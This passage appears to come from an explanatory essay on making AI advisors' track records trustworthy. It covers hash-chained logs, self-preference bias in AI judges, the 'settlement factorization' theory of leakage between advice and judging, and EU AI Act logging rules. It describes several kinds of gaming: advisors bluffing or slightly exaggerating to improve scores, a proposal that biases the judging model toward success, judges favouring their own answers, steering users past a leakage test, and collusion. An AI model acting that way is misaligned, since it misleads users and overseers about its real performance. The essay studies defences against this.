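Ordinary software logs are more likely to lack the uptake line than any other. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* observes that current logs typically cover inputs, outputs, model versions and errors, and proposes adding who made the final decision and how people exercised oversight. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) found similar gaps in records of AI agents. For example, a log may show that an agent sent a message but not which user request authorised the recipient. Developers keep such logs mainly to find bugs, and the logs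 can be complete for that purpose.

### Making edits visible

None of this helps if the record-keeper can quietly change an entry. The usual protection is a *hash*, a short string that software computes from a text. Changing even one character of the text changes the hash. Each entry includes the hash of the one before it, so if someone edits entry 40, its new hash won't match the one stored in entry 41. Someone with full control of the log could recompute every hash from there on, so the record-keeper also sends the latest hash to an outsider, perhaps every night. The outsider can't read the users' conversations from the hash but can later use it to prove that the log has changed.

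Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* describes a logging system for AI agents in which every action gets a signed receipt, the receipts form a chain, and the agent has no access to the signing key. The chain can't reveal a conversation that was never logged, but users could show that it was missing if they were given copies of their receipts. If a record-keeper left out 5% of cases, an outsider who checked 100 randomly chosen receipts would have a 99.4% chance of finding at least one gap.

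A tamper-evident log preserves inaccurate entries as well as accurate ones, so it matters a great deal who decides what each entry lists as the outcome.

### Who judges the outcome

The dishwasher outcome takes little judgment. The judge can use the user's video to answer one question, whether the machine worked on 12 March 2026, without ever seeing the advice. Other outcomes, such as whether a change of career worked out, are harder to settle, and a record-keeper with thousands of them will be tempted to use an AI judge.

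The advisor's own model is a poor choice of judge. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) had AI models rank answers to medical questions, including their own. Every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges ranked that same answer. This comparison is better than counting how often a judge picks its own answer, because that answer may be the best one. Answers from the Qwen model came first in fewer than 1% of judgments, yet Qwen ranked them higher than the rest of the panel did.

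Hiding which model had written each answer removed only about 8% of the bias. Detailed marking criteria don't eliminate it either, since *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found the bias in judges that used them. It was stronger when a judge recognised an answer as its own. On tests of health advice and coding, it was also stronger when the answer was long. A sibling model may not be an independent enough judge, because *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites studies in which judges favoured models from their own family or models that behaved similarly.

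Some of this apparent favouritism may be ordinary error. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a model that gets a hard question wrong is also likely to misjudge the answers to it. It therefore compares how often a judge prefers its own wrong answer with how often it prefers one from an equally capable model. If those rates were 40% and 30%, only the 10-point difference would count as self-preference. This changes the estimate of the bias, but a judge that errs on the questions its own model gets wrong is unsuitable whatever the reason.

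A judge from another developer is better but still imperfect. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reviews evidence that AI judges also respond to an answer's length, tone and position in a list. People should therefore check a random sample of the verdicts.

### Settlement factorization

The principle behind all of this is that advice may influence what the user does but not how the advice is judged. Della Penna develops this principle mathematically under the name *settlement factorization*. In the paper's main example, a company wants to move a computer system and asks several AI providers for proposals. A single language model could read the proposals, choose a provider, decide whether the job succeeded and set the payment. A provider might then win the contract with a proposal that also biases the model toward judging the work a success.

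Under settlement factorization, the proposals still help decide who gets the job, but the payment depends on a *label*, a verdict on how the job went. The label comes from hidden tests, later audits or other evidence that the provider can't rewrite. Splitting the work between two prompts is not enough if the second model still reads the proposal or a summary based on it.

The advice usually still has some influence on the judge. *Leakage*, written ε, measures how far the actual judge's verdicts differ from those of a reference judge whom the advice can't influence. For a right-or-wrong label, it is the largest gap between the two judges' probabilities of deciding "right", with the user's decision and the other evidence held fixed. Suppose the reference judge would call a repair a success with probability 0.70, and the actual judge, who has read the assistant's confident reply, would call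 it a success with probability 0.73. Leakage is then at least 0.03.

An advisor's *margin* is how much better it can expect to score by being honest than by misreporting. Della Penna proves that

margin with the actual judge ≥ margin with the reference judge − 2*L*ε

Here *L* is a limit on how much the score can change when only the label changes. For a Brier score between 0 and 1, *L* is 1. The 2 is there because leakage can worsen an honest advisor's score by up to *L*ε and improve a dishonest advisor's score by up to *L*ε.

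The forecaster whose real estimate is 70% has an expected Brier score of 0.21 if she reports it honestly and 0.30 if she bluffs with 100%, so honesty is better by a margin of 0.09. Leakage of 0.03 reduces that margin by at most 2 × 1 × 0.03 = 0.06, to 0.03, so honesty still scores better. Leakage of 0.05 could reduce it by 0.10, which is more than the margin, so honesty is no longer guaranteed to score better. The bound is cautious in this case, because leakage of 0.03 can reduce the margin for this particular bluff by no more than 0.042. For some other scoring rules the full reduction can occur, so no better general bound exists.

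Small exaggerations are much harder to rule out. Reporting 75% instead of 70% worsens the forecaster's expected score by only 0.05² = 0.0025, so the bound guarantees honesty only if leakage is below 0.00125, or about one verdict in 800.

The advisor may also gain something from the decision, as a shop's assistant does when it sells a new dishwasher. If *D* is the most it can gain, in points, honest advice is safe when

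margin with the reference judge > *D* + 2*L*ε

With a margin of 0.09, a *D* of 0.05 and leakage of 0.03, the right-hand side is 0.11 and the condition fails. The record-keeper could respond in two ways:

- **Raise the stakes.** If the score matters more than 0.05 ÷ (0.09 − 0.06) = 1.67 times as much to the advisor, the condition holds again. This can't work if leakage is 0.05, because the reward for fooling the judge grows as fast as the reward for honesty.
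- **Audit at random.** If the reference judge decides a share *p* of cases, leakage falls to (1 − *p*)ε. Here, any share above one-third is enough. The advisor must not be able to predict or influence which cases the reference judge will get.

When nobody can observe an outcome, an advisor's label can come from the other advisors' answers, as long as its own answer isn't counted. Suppose 11 advisors each have an 80% chance of being right about the same yes-or-no fact. If their scores depend on the group's decision and its result, one advisor's answer rarely changes the decision, so honesty adds at most 0.026 points to its score when one point is at stake. If each advisor is instead scored on whether it agrees with the majority of the other ten, honesty adds 0.58 points.

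### What the theory assumes and leaves open

The theorem applies only to scores with a limited range, which excludes scoring rules with unlimited penalties. It also assumes the margin with the reference judge. Proper scoring rules provide that margin only if the advice doesn't change the odds of each label, and that condition fails whenever the user follows the advice and sees only the chosen option's result. An advisor that talks users out of method A would pass a leakage test perfectly. Preventing that still requires choosing actions at random, using competing advisors or applying another remedy for steering.

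Della Penna also leaves out advisors that collude and companies that enter the same advisor under several names. A reference judge with bad standards is another problem, because an advisor can be scored against the wrong goal even when there is no leakage.

Leakage is also hard to measure. The record-keeper can show a judge the same cases with and without the advisor's reply and compare the verdicts, but this only establishes a minimum for the leakage. An upper limit has to come from the design, for example by adding controlled random noise to the verdicts so that no single reply can shift them much. The noise also makes the score less informative. Della Penna conjectures without proof that any advice system that is robust in certain ways can be rebuilt in this form. Della Penna also proposes experiments but reports no results.

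For an ordinary track record, the judge shouldn't see the reply, the advisor shouldn't supply the evidence, and a second judge should decide a random share of cases.

### Publishing more than one score

The published record should include the main score under the rules fixed in advance, the share of cases scored, and the scores under the main alternative rules. For the 100-case log, it could read, "56% right, 90% of cases scored, 56% to 83% under other rules." Mahale plans to report one result across a grid of thresholds for the same reason, arguing that "a single cell is a tuned number".

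The width of the range shows how much the score depends on the choice of rules. If another assistant scored between 68% and 72% under the same set of rules, most of its advice must have been clear enough that the choice hardly mattered. The record should also state how many outcomes are unknown and how many users followed the advice. Outsiders should be able to download the coded entries and apply their own rules.

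### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime (*Article 12*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) lists AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement among these systems. Advice about appliances such as dishwashers is not among the uses listed. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the logging duty for these high-risk systems to 2 December 2027.

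The Act lets providers decide most of what their logs contain. Mahale finds that the Act sets minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits. For other systems, the logs must help to identify risks and monitor how the system works. Some people affected by high-risk AI decisions have had a right to an explanation since August 2026, but no one has to keep the logs that could support one until about 16 months after that date.

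The minimum time for keeping logs is short for a track record. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, organisations that use high-risk systems must keep the logs for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law, such as data protection law, provides otherwise. If advice takes a year to prove right or wrong, an organisation that kept logs only for the minimum would delete the record six months too early.

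The provision closest to a track record is in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 72*, which requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime to check that it still complies with the Act. It has no rule for matching outcomes to advice, so a provider could use any of the counting rules in the 100-case log.

Two technical standards are meant to fill in the details, but neither was final as of June 2026, according to Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026). The draft international standard, CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), would suit a record of advice fairly well. It describes entries with a time, a source and a type of event, such as a user overriding the system, and it covers checks for tampering. The draft European standard, CEN's *prEN 18229-1*, defines traceability as the ability to verify that a system worked like the version put on the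 market and within its intended purpose. An assistant could meet that definition while consistently giving bad advice. However, when harm is irreversible, the draft requires logs to be kept until people can identify the harm.

*Agentic process evidence* (2026) quotes a standard from the security organisation OWASP for recording the approver's identity, the time and the "decision outcomes" of certain AI actions. Such a record would show who approved a payment, but probably not whether the payment was a good idea. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues more generally that a log can satisfy the wording of a logging duty and still not help with the question someone later needs to answer.

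### What a strict record costs

Logging software takes little work to set up. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a company that set up a logging system for its AI features in about 32 hours of work. But the system recorded use by customer organisation, and identifying individuals would have required changes to the company's login system and raised privacy concerns. Building a track record requires a way to reach individual users, because only they can report what they did and how it turned out.

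The conversations are sensitive, since people ask about their health, money and relationships. *When Agents Act Unwatched* argues against keeping everything and for limits on what the records are used for, who can see them and how long they are stored. A record-keeper can store the coded fields separately from the text and give auditors only what a dispute requires. *Traccia* (2026) describes a logging platform that adds hashes of the AI's inputs and outputs and removes sensitive details before the data leaves the system. If a user asks for deletion, the record-keeper can erase the text and leave its hash in the chain. The software should mix a random number into each hash and erase that number along with the text. Otherwise, someone could guess a short message and check the guess against the hash.

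Judging a case's outcome takes far more labour than logging the case. At 15 minutes a case, judging a million cases would take 250,000 hours. A random sample of 400 would take 100 hours and give a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points if the success rate is 70%. The record-keeper has to draw the sample before anyone knows the outcomes.

Missing responses from users are a bigger problem than sample size. In the earlier Kenyan study, only about 39% of patients answered the follow-up call. If 156 of 400 users answer and 109 of them had a good result, the success rate among those who answered is 70%, but the true rate among all 400 could be anywhere from 27% to 88%, depending on the other 244. Spending money on reaching those 244 would improve the record more than spending it on a larger sample.

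Strict rules can also make the advice worse. Suppose a repair is the right choice 80% of the time when the quote is below £150 and 40% of the time when it is higher, and half of all quotes are below £150. An assistant that says "repair it if the quote is below £150" is giving useful advice. If the record-keeper counts every unmet condition as an error, the assistant scores 40%, but it could score 60% by always recommending a repair. Voiding advice whose condition is unmet gives it 80% with 50% coverage, but again creates an incentive to attach unlikely conditions. Asking for advice on both sides of the limit avoids both problems.

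Scoring only first answers would discourage useful revisions in the same way, which is another reason to score the version the user acted on. Safety warnings such as "unplug it first" shouldn't affect the score, since they don't make the recommendation harder to judge.
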